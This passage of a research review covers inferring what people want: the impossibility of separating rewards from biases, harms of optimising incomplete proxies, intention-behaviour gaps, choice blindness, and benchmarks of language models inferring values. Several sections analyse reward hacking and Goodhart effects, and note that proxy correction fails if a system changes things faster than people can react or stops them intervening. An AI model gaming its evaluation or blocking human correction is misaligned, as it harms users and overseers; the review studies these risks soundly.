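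Inferring rewards can also work well at scale. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But the assumption that people act sensibly on their preferences is safer for driving to work than for joining a gym, because most people know how to get where they are going.

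### Why simplicity can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what remains if an observer drops that assumption. They describe a person by an equation:

behaviour = planner(reward)

The reward is what she wants, expressed as a score for each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her biases, forgetfulness and bad habits. The observer sees only her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation, so that a shortage of data can't be the cause of any difficulty.

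Suppose Ruth goes home most evenings instead of to the gym. Here are four explanations, all of which fit everything she does:

| What Ruth wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To exercise, although rest is tempting | She gives too much weight to comfort when she is tired |
| To do exactly what she does, every evening | She always takes the best option |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine that ignores her wants |
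| The opposite of everything she does | She always takes the worst option |

Only the tiredness explanation is believable. Armstrong and Mindermann call the others degenerate, and proving that they fit takes only a line or two. For any behaviour, one can define a reward that gives 1 point for that behaviour and 0 for anything else. More generally, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is a serious problem for a helper that relies on such evidence to serve Ruth. Whatever the helper does, it can't rule out some set of wants under which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

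Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit, can't exclude degenerate explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In the shortest explanation that fits Ruth, running the planner on the reward produces her behaviour, so adding a line or two turns the explanation into a program for her behaviour. Another line or two, such as "she wants whatever this program does, and takes the best option", turns that program into a degenerate explanation, which is only a few lines longer than the shortest one.

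An even more awkward rival takes the sensible explanation and reverses the sign of everything Ruth wants, then reverses her planner too, so that it pursues what it previously avoided. The two reversals cancel, leaving her behaviour exactly the same, and the description is barely longer. Simplicity therefore gives an observer no reason to believe that Ruth wants to be healthy rather than ill.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation takes up a single character. The results hold for any language that has short ways to express "take the largest" and "reverse the sign", as ordinary languages do. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible explanations are much longer than degenerate ones, because they have to specify the size of each bias in each setting. They argue for this and state it as a conjecture,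 but don't prove it. The negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even a short sensible explanation would only tie with the degenerate ones.

The observer in the theorem can already predict everything Ruth will do, and all four explanations give the same predictions, so the theorem does not limit prediction. It matters to anyone who wants to work out what Ruth was trying to do, or to do better for her than she does for herself.

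### What ordinary knowledge of people adds

An observer needs some further assumption about what people are likely to want or what kinds of mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Bradley–Terry contains one, since it treats every choice of a lower-scored option as random noise. This strong assumption is often false, because people make many of their mistakes in a consistent direction. If Ruth goes home four evenings out of five, Bradley–Terry can only imply that she prefers going home.

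One of their examples shows that the same action can fit exactly opposite motives, depending on what we assume about how a person judges the situation. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and be judging her chances by his confidence.

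Observers could settle the question if they could look inside Alice's head and see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's manner, as long as the parts of her thinking meant what they appeared to mean. With a human Alice, most observers would wait for a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. That is good practice, but it works only if Alice pursues what she wants when she has the facts.

People make such assumptions all the time without noticing, and they often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. This ordinary knowledge rules out the degenerate explanations, such as the one in which Ruth wants the opposite of everything she does.

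Common sense is less helpful for choosing between similar explanations. Two friends who know Ruth well could disagree about whether she goes home because she gives in to tiredness or because, on balance, she would rather rest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. People even describe their own values differently depending on something as trivial as the order of the questions. So common sense rules out absurd motives but leaves some important questions open, including whether someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict really is unwilling.

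Engineers can sometimes use data in place of common sense. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned to infer goals from examples of behaviour paired with the goal behind each one, without assuming that anyone acted rationally. It scored close to the maximum on an existing test of inferring goals from flawed behaviour. In robotics tasks, it inferred the goal from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. This gets round the theorem because the pairs supply the missing assumption. However, the researchers knew the goals in those tasks, and the method requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples. Nobody has a list of Ruth's true motives to train on, and the nearest substitute, her own account of them, may be wrong.

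Roughly correct assumptions about how people act are not always good enough. Schwarzer and colleagues review work showing that a wrong model of human behaviour almost always leads to a wrong inferred reward. In some settings with continuous movement, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in what people are inferred to want. These are mostly worst cases, but they are a reason to check an inferred motive with the person before acting on it.

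Language models are in a better position than the observer in the theorem, because human writing is full of sentences like "she meant to go but she was exhausted". A model trained on it can learn much of the common sense that behaviour alone doesn't provide. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since writing is behaviour too, and inferring what people want from what they write requires a normative assumption. But the assumption is reasonable, and people rely on it with each other. In practice, a system that has Ruth's words as well as her clicks is unlikely to conclude that she wants to be ill, though it could still easily assume she acted for the usual reason when she had a different one.

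### Acting on a score that leaves something out

A system that misses a motive can form a wrong belief about someone, and if it acts, it can also change the thing it failed to record. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this harms the person. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point having more of one attribute means having less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a system a proxy, a score that counts some of the attributes and omits at least one, and the system raises that score as far as it can.

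If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because as long as any of it is left, the system can trade a little of it for more of an included attribute.

That needn't be a disaster, because the floor might be acceptable. The main theorem gives the exact condition for disaster, which is that for every level of utility, the set of achievable states of the world at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, there is no such guarantee.

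A small example has the same structure. Someone with ten free hours a week spends *a* of them watching videos and *b* with friends. Her true utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before. A video service uses ln *a* as a proxy for her utility.

| Hours of video, hours with friends | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
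| 2, 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5, 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Beyond five hours of video, the proxy keeps rising towards a ceiling of about 2.303, while true utility falls without limit. The trade-off worsens as the hours increase. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 hours adds less than 0.01 to the proxy but lowers the viewer's true utility by about 2.3.

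Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example in which the designers of a recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, total utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it began. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed a version of this in 1991. They found that people working under incentives shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this result to AI systems with a fixed amount of effort to spend. They assume that such a system is driven partly by its evaluation and partly by the true goal, and argue that it will still put too little effort into whatever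 the evaluation misses.

On that assumption the damage can be mild. If the video service weighted its proxy and the viewer's true utility equally, it would settle on 6.67 hours of video and 3.33 hours with friends. Her utility would be 3.10, only slightly below the best possible 3.22. The extreme results in the table come from a system that pursues only the proxy and has the power to maximize it.

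### When leaving something out does no harm

Omitting a motive can be harmful even when the value of one motive doesn't depend on how much there is of the other. (Economists call such motives separable too, though Flanigan and Si's sense of the word concerns separate cases.) In the video example, an hour with friends is worth the same to the viewer however much video she watches, and the omission still ruins her week. Separability is one of a set of conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove are together sufficient for harm. The others are that extra amounts of each attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they use, eventually close to none, and that they always use at least some minimum amount of resources.

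If the service and the viewer's friends didn't compete for the same resources, she would see her friends for five hours a week no matter what the service did. Leaving them out of the proxy would then do her no harm, and every gain in the proxy would be a gain for her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that improving a suitable proxy always improves true utility when the omitted attributes don't change. Their first remedy is therefore to build systems that avoid affecting anything the proxy leaves out. They admit that this is hard, because the designer doesn't have a list of what to leave alone.

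Weak optimisation can also be harmless, depending on where it starts. A viewer with two hours of video and eight with friends has too little video, and moving her to five hours of each raises both the proxy and her true utility. Five hours of each is the best point, but going slightly past it, to 5.1 hours of video, lowers her true utility by only 0.0004. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps are beneficial if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, and if the system wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes into one the proxy contains.

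Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about much more capable systems. They study agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes in a world where the vast majority of outcomes are nearly worthless. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. Random or simple behaviour is safe because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

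How strongly a score can safely be optimised also depends on its errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The highest-scoring option out of a million may be excellent, or its score may be far too high. Picking the top scorer keeps working well if excellent options are common compared with huge errors, but if huge errors are more common, strong selection becomes useless and eventually harmful.

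A short list of options also limits the damage. An assistant that doesn't know about the doctor's warning and has to choose between gym A and gym B can at worst recommend the less suitable one. Assistants that act through many tools have less of this protection. Wang and Huang argue that each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so evaluation covers a shrinking share of these interactions unless spending on it grows as fast. This assumes that each check covers only one pair. A learned evaluator might generalise from some pairs to others, and the number of checks needed would then grow more slowly.

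The remaining remedy is to keep revising the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the person checks the world at regular intervals, then switches the system off or gives it a new proxy containing whatever now matters most. If the system also leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, and each new proxy includes both the most and the least valuable attributes at that moment, the process ends at the best achievable state. This requires that the system not change things faster than the person can react or stop her from intervening. She also has to notice what the proxy omits. Designers often omit an attribute because it is hard to measure, so she may not see it falling until little of it is left.

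## Psychological studies of stated intentions and reported motives

Some remedies for missing motives rely on asking people. Flanigan and Si, for instance, would have people describe their priorities in words. Asking works only if people tend to do what they say they intend and know why they want what they want. Psychologists have tested both assumptions for decades, mostly in studies unrelated to AI, and neither holds completely.

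### Measuring intention

Psychologists usually measure an intention by asking people to rate, often from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree with a statement like "I intend to exercise at least five times a week". They later find out what each person did. Much of this work rests on the theory of planned behaviour, which treats intention as the immediate cause of action. In this theory, intention depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social norms around it and how much control she thinks she has over it.

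*The Best Laid Plans* (Sas, Hamilton and Hagger, 2022) explains that intention in such theories means how much effort someone is prepared to invest. Effort is a matter of degree, whereas a person either has or hasn't made the commitment Bratman describes. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) defines an exercise intention as how far someone desires to exercise. A person can therefore score 6 because she has settled on a plan or because she likes the idea of exercising, so her answer is already a simplified representation before any AI system processes it.

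### How well intentions predict behaviour

Yang and colleagues combined 92 studies of exercise, with 47,548 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour. Squaring the correlation shows that intention explains 17% of the variance in behaviour (roughly, the differences between people). Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report 18 to 23% from reviews of many kinds of behaviour, while Sas and colleagues give 20 to 40%. Conner and Norman also cite seven studies of physical activity that compared people whose intentions stayed the same with those whose intentions changed.

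| Evidence | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Many behaviours (Conner and Norman) | 0.42 to 0.48 | 18 to 23% |
| Many behaviours (Sas and colleagues) | 0.45 to 0.63 | 20 to 40% |
| Exercise (Yang and colleagues) | 0.41 | 17% |
| Physical activity, stable intentions (Conner and Norman) | 0.60 | 36% |
| Physical activity, unstable intentions (Conner and Norman) | 0.27 | 7% |

Explaining 17% of the variance is less useful than it may sound. Someone who guesses how much each person exercises, and then learns everyone's stated intention, can reduce the typical error by only about 9%. (Yang and colleagues also give a figure of 28%, from a separate statistical model. With intention as the only predictor, that would require a correlation of 0.53, so 17% is the safer figure.)

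Correlations in the individual samples vary widely around the average, from −0.04 among 673 people in Korea to 0.77 among 133 young people in Singapore. Results also depend on how behaviour is measured. In one review that Conner and Norman cite, intention and perceived control together explained 26% of the variance in self-reported physical activity, but only 12% when activity was measured objectively. People who claim strong intentions may also exaggerate what they did.

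A stated intention is better evidence of later behaviour when it is negative. Conner and Norman reanalysed a survey of almost 1,000 adults who rated, from 1 to 7, their intention to do the recommended amount of physical activity, and who reported a month later whether they had done it in all four weeks. Nobody who chose 1 or 2 had done so, compared with 9% of those who chose 3, 17% at 4, the neutral point, 28% at 5, 33% at 6 and 51% at 7. A system that predicted failure for everyone below the neutral point would nearly always be right, but for those who chose 7, either prediction would be wrong about half the time. The test was strict, since someone who did the recommended amount in three of the four weeks counted as having failed.

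Correlations can't establish that intentions cause behaviour, because someone with a running habit will both intend to run and run. Experimenters therefore try to strengthen some people's intentions and compare them with the other participants. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) describes a meta-analysis in which such interventions shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-to-large change, and behaviour by 0.33, a small-to-medium one. A standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average. Exercise experiments cited by Yang and colleagues shifted intentions by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15.

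Conner and Norman think these experiments show a much weaker link than the correlational studies do, because the effects on behaviour amount to correlations of only 0.08 to 0.18. But those figures appear to relate behaviour to whether a person received the intervention, and the interventions changed intentions only moderately. Dividing the change in behaviour by the change in intention gives 0.50 for the meta-analysis and 0.33 for exercise, compared with Yang and colleagues' 0.41. If the interventions worked only by changing intentions, then intentions do affect behaviour, about as modestly as the correlational studies suggest.

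### What strengthens the link

Stable intentions explain about five times as much of the variance in behaviour as unstable ones. This is partly because people sometimes change their minds before they have a chance to act, which leaves the record of their intention out of date. A system can deal with this by asking them again.

Nearly all the correlational studies concern behavioural intentions, such as exercising five times a week. A goal intention, such as getting fit, leaves open what the person will do. User profiles often contain goals (Ruth's had "wants to get fit"), so the studies' figures may overstate how well such profiles predict behaviour.

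The motive behind an intention can also affect whether a person acts on it. According to Conner and Norman, intentions predict behaviour better when they are based on a person's own feelings about the behaviour than when they are based on social norms. In one study of several health behaviours, intentions based on expecting to regret not acting were the most predictive. Two people who both rate their intention as 6 can therefore have different chances of following through, and a system that records only the 6 can't distinguish them.

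Sometimes external obstacles keep people from acting on their intentions. Yang and colleagues found an average correlation between intentions and behaviour of 0.46 in middle-income samples and 0.18 in low-income ones, although they had only two low-income samples. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal is harder to reach for people with less time and fewer resources. For example, a user who says she intends to go running may mean it but be unable to afford a babysitter.

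Planning can help people carry out their intentions. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "if I encounter this situation, I will do that". In one experiment that Wieber and colleagues describe, all the participants set a goal of collecting a food coupon on their way to the cafeteria. Of those who also planned when, where and how to do it, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. A meta-analysis of 94 studies found that implementation intentions improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

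Planning doesn't always have this effect. Sas and colleagues had 142 students press a key whenever a number appeared on a screen, and asked some of them to plan to respond especially fast to the number 5. The plan made no difference to their reaction times. In Yang and colleagues' statistical model, plans had no clear direct link with exercise, only an indirect one through people's monitoring of their progress and the effort they made. Still, to predict whether someone will exercise, an assistant would probably do better to ask "When will you go?" than "How keen are you?", and the first question might also make the person more likely to go.

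### Two ways to define the gap

*Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers studying the gap between intention and behaviour often don't measure the gap they are interested in. Some define it as the share of variance in behaviour that intention leaves unexplained, which is over 70% for physical activity in the reviews the paper cites. Others define it as the share of intenders who fail to act, which one meta-analysis put at 46%. The two definitions can give opposite answers. If everyone did exactly half the exercise sessions they had intended, intention would leave no variance unexplained, but the failure rate would be 100%. Unexplained variance is the relevant measure for a system that predicts behaviour, and the failure rate is the relevant one for a system that helps people carry out their plans.

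Jekauc and colleagues also object that both measures compare different people, although the gap is supposed to be between a person's intentions and their own behaviour. A person's intentions vary a good deal from day to day. Changes within the same person accounted for about half the variance in intentions to be physically active in one study and 71% in another. A pattern across people can even reverse within individuals. Among more than 7,000 adults, healthier people were more active, but individuals became more active after their health declined.

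Another problem is that researchers often ask about one thing and measure another, such as an intention to exercise regularly for six months and the minutes of activity in a single week. This mismatch makes intentions look less predictive than they are. Jekauc and colleagues would instead ask people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then record whether they went. Their paper is a conceptual review, so it doesn't establish how much of the gap between intention and behaviour would remain with better-matched measures. Unreliable questionnaires seem to explain little of the gap, since correcting for measurement error raised the correlation between intention and behaviour only from 0.40 to 0.43 in one review that Conner and Norman cite.

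### Whether people know their own motives

Someone who does what she intends may still be wrong about her reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

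The study shows that people can overlook a cause of their choice. It is weaker evidence about motives, because hardly anyone would regard the position of a pair of stockings as a reason to want it, and the pairs were identical, so there was no good reason to choose one over another.

Choice-blindness experiments test people's reasons more directly. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% counting every form of detection. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that shoppers detected no more than a third of similar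 swaps with jam and tea.

The participants' explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional for choices they hadn't made as for choices they had. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. A confident, detailed explanation can therefore be false.

People may have noticed the swaps and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) questions this. The researchers ran a computer version with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen in surprise. The pupils widened whether or not participants had mentioned the swap. Afterwards, participants correctly identified about 66% of the swaps they had let pass. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

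Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps when the pictures were colour photographs, but only 29% when they were faces like those in the original experiment. The new findings are therefore stronger evidence against choice blindness as a general fact about people than against the 2005 result. Grassi and colleagues also cite studies in which people detected most swaps when they cared about the choice, including one in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate.

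If people notice that a photograph has been swapped, they know more about their choices than Johansson and colleagues supposed, but what they say is no more reliable. Ten participants in the photograph experiment reported no swap at the time, but all ten later said they had noticed. Eight of them said they had still given reasons for choosing the wrong picture, so a system that stored those reasons would have stored false ones.

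Wu tried the method on the kind of task that produces training data for chat assistants. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed participants the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu treats this as evidence that preference data are unreliable, but the swap came after people had chosen, and ordinary data collection has no such step. The experiment is better evidence against relying on written justifications to supply the reasons that a choice leaves out.

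People are much more accurate when they report what mattered across many choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes or between films, with nine attributes listed for each option. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant had given each attribute, and compared the estimates with the participant's own account. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

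Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did, so the participants evidently knew something that their choices didn't reveal. Morris and colleagues think older studies underestimated self-knowledge partly because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, whereas only 40% of the participants in this study did.

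The task made self-knowledge easier in one respect, because a table listed the possible motives for participants. If someone picked a film to impress a friend, the study could not record that motive. About half the participants in the home studies also relied on a single attribute, although the other participants were still accurate.

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), parents' ratings of how important each school feature was had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weights revealed by their choices between schools. These parents seem to have done worse than Morris and colleagues' participants, but the two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues measured whether each person knew which attributes mattered most to her. The parents' correlation measures whether those who rated a feature higher than other parents did also gave it more weight than other parents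 did. This is harder, since few people know how strongly others feel, but a system needs such comparisons to treat users differently. Using the parents' stated weights would have changed only 16% of the choices, so wrong weights did limited damage, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

### Preferences that form in the answering

People sometimes have no settled preference to report. Wu cites Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the idea that people construct preferences when asked for them. Choice-blindness experiments offer some support for this. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in earlier studies came to like the rejected option more after an experimenter had passed it off as their choice. Grassi and colleagues suspect that unsure participants knowingly changed their minds, which would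 also mean that the procedure altered the preference it was supposed to reveal.

Questions about intentions can have similar effects. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, asking people how much they would regret not exercising made their stated intentions a better predictor of their recorded visits to a sports centre. Questions about regret seem to help only when they come before the question about intention, presumably because people then take regret into account as they form the intention.

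If someone makes up a preference on the spot when asked, a record of it may be a poor guide to what she would choose if the developer asked differently. Asking her to explain at length won't necessarily help, since she may make up the explanation on the spot too.

Some errors that look like failures of an AI system therefore start with what the person said. A system could store a person's stated intention to exercise word for word, or simulate her well enough to reproduce all her questionnaire answers, and still predict her exercise badly. To predict it better, the system would need to know about her habits, her plans and the obstacles she faces. Personalising a response requires less information, because a rough idea of what matters to her is often enough and people can usually supply one. The chance that she won't follow through is no reason for an assistant to interpret her request differently.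 Someone who asks for a marathon training plan wants a plan for a marathon, even if she will probably stop training early.

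## Experiments on whether language models find the value behind a choice

People can't always explain their choices, so a system may have to infer their reasons from what they choose. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. In its motivating example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who spend more time explaining treatment options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that understood what she values would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that had learned only that she chooses family doctors would recommend only them, and might steer her away from a specialist who would suit her better.

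### How the benchmark works

Ashkinaze and colleagues deliberately made values coincide with surface features. For each invented user, they picked two values, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, and two surface features, such as frequent and minimal feedback. The user then repeatedly chose between two AI assistants for a job such as legal work. In this example, she always chose the assistant that avoided harm and gave frequent feedback over the one that corrected past errors and gave minimal feedback.

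The test question swapped the surface features, so that the assistant that avoided harm now gave little feedback and the one that corrected errors gave frequent feedback. The model's prediction of which assistant she would choose showed whether it relied on the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (frequent feedback).

The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate surface features and kept 20 that people tended to rate as shallow. They then sampled 400 combinations of values, features and settings such as healthcare or finance. Each prompt showed a model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices and asked one test question. There were ten test questions for each combination at each number of choices, or 12,000 in all. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google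 and Meta.

The models followed the value in only 30% of their predictions, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a smaller follow-up, asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and their written reasons often mentioned the surface feature. Telling them to go by the user's underlying values raised the average to 33%.

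Larger models did slightly worse overall, but this pattern is weak. The smaller model did better in three of five comparisons between models of the same family. The gap was widest for Llama 3, where the small version scored 37% and the large one 24%. For Gemini, the larger version did better.

These results come from models released up to April 2025, none of which was a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. No one appears to have published a rerun on models released in 2026, so the 30% figure may not hold for current models.

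### What a reasonable observer would predict

It isn't obvious that 30% is a bad score, because everything the user did fits both explanations equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows what follows from this:

new odds = old odds × P(her choices, if she follows the value) / P(her choices, if she follows the feature)

Both explanations make the same choices equally probable, so seeing those choices doesn't change the odds between them. If an observer starts out thinking that the patient is twice as likely to care about explanations as about family medicine, the observer should still think so after seeing her choose 40 doctors. That may be why extra examples didn't help the models, which followed the value 31% of the time after 5 examples and 30% after 20 or 40.

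The benchmark therefore mostly measures what models assume before they see any choices. The models were asked which option the user would more likely choose, so an observer who leaned even slightly towards values should have picked the option that matched the user's value every time, while one with no leaning would have scored about 50%. The models usually leaned towards surface features, but this depended on the value. When the user's preferred value was respect for tradition, they picked the option that matched it 51% of the time.

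In the doctors example, favouring the surface feature would probably be a mistake, because people generally pick a type of doctor to suit their illness, and few have a lasting taste for family medicine. An observer knows this even though the choices don't show it. The right answers to the benchmark's own questions are less clear. Someone choosing legal software probably wants it both to avoid harm and to correct errors, and she may have a stronger opinion about how often it interrupts her. If she cares about both the value and the feature, the answer depends on which matters more to her. Her earlier choices can't show that, just as records from a single gym couldn't show how much its customers cared about health. She is also fictional, so nobody can check what she would have chosen.

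The scoring assumes that values guide choices more strongly than surface features do. Ashkinaze and colleagues define deep values partly in Frankfurt's terms, as things people want to want. But Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug he doesn't want to want, so predicting someone's behaviour accurately may mean predicting a choice that goes against their values. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the scores themselves.

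It would help to know how people answer the same questions, but the researchers never gave people the main task. Their three studies with people checked the materials instead:

- In the first, 28 people rated whether pairs of options differed in deep values or shallow preferences. They classified 70% correctly, leaving aside neutral ratings, and 91% among the features that the researchers kept. The second figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which features to keep.
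- In the second, 20 people learned which value a user preferred and predicted her choice. They picked the option that matched the value 91% of the time.
- In the third, 21 people matched descriptions of assistants to combinations of a value and a feature, with 98% accuracy. They could have done this from the feature alone.

The follow-up with explicit instructions is stronger evidence against the models, because they no longer had to guess whether the user's underlying values or her shallow preferences should take priority. They were told to defer to the values if the two conflicted, but still did so only 33% of the time. When they were given the value, as in the second study with people, they picked the matching option 95% of the time, which shows that they could recognise an option that fitted a value even though they rarely identified the value from a series of choices.

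The wording may explain some of this failure. One example description presents frequent updates as a form of transparency, which also sounds like a value. Without human scores on this version, it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

As with the gyms, one choice that the explanations predict differently is better evidence than forty that they don't. Suppose the patient has a rash and picks a dermatologist who explains things over a family doctor who doesn't. If each explanation allows for one uncharacteristic choice in ten, the observer should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.1, which raises them from 2:1 to 18:1. An assistant could also ask the patient which explanation is right.

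Developers can try to build similar evidence into training data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes rewriting an answer people preferred so that it keeps its substance but takes on the surface features of another answer, then treating the two versions as a tie. A model trained on such ties should stop rewarding those surface features. But someone first has to decide which features are superficial, and which ones are can vary from person to person. A doctor's accent might be irrelevant to most patients but important to one who is hard of hearing.

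### Assuming that people choose sensibly

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same behaviour fits many motives, so to infer what someone wants, an observer also has to assume something about how people make mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) investigates what models available in 2024 assume.

In their first experiment, models predicted people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain against a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The simplest rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. In this example, both gambles have an expected value of $5. If the prize were $12, the rule would favour taking the chance, though a cautious person might still prefer the certain $5.

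People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would do, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule, but only at 0.61 with people's actual choices. The results were similar when models estimated what share of people would choose each gamble.

Models that answered without reasoning didn't show this excess of rationality, but they didn't predict people any better. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices was 0.60 without reasoning and 0.64 with it. Without reasoning, the model sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Oddly, GPT-4o came closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

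The second experiment tested how models interpret choices. Models compared 47 decisions in which someone chose a group of sweets that included one particular sweet, judging how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked it. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is better evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it ranked the decisions almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

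The rankings agreed so closely because people, like the models, tend to assume that others choose rationally. Agreement with human observers is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood someone. Human scores on the Deep Value Benchmark would show whether models interpret choices as people do, but people and models could both be wrong about the person who made the choices.

Assuming that people are rational often does little harm when a system personalises a response. The assumption is riskier when the system predicts behaviour, and digital twins can likewise act more rationally than the particular people they simulate. The assumption can also mislead a system that tries to interpret what someone wants, since it would treat Ruth's tired evenings at home as proof that she would rather not exercise.

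### Learning preferences that the researchers already know

Researchers can check a model's inferences directly if they simulate the user. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated 624 travellers, each with weights for a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which the traveller preferred. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

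They compared the models with an ideal assistant that starts by treating every possible set of weights as equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule exactly. People also played the assistant for 48 of the travellers. Some models were given extra training, one group on examples with the correct answers and another on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes.

| Who recommended the flight | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
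|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best model without extra training | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
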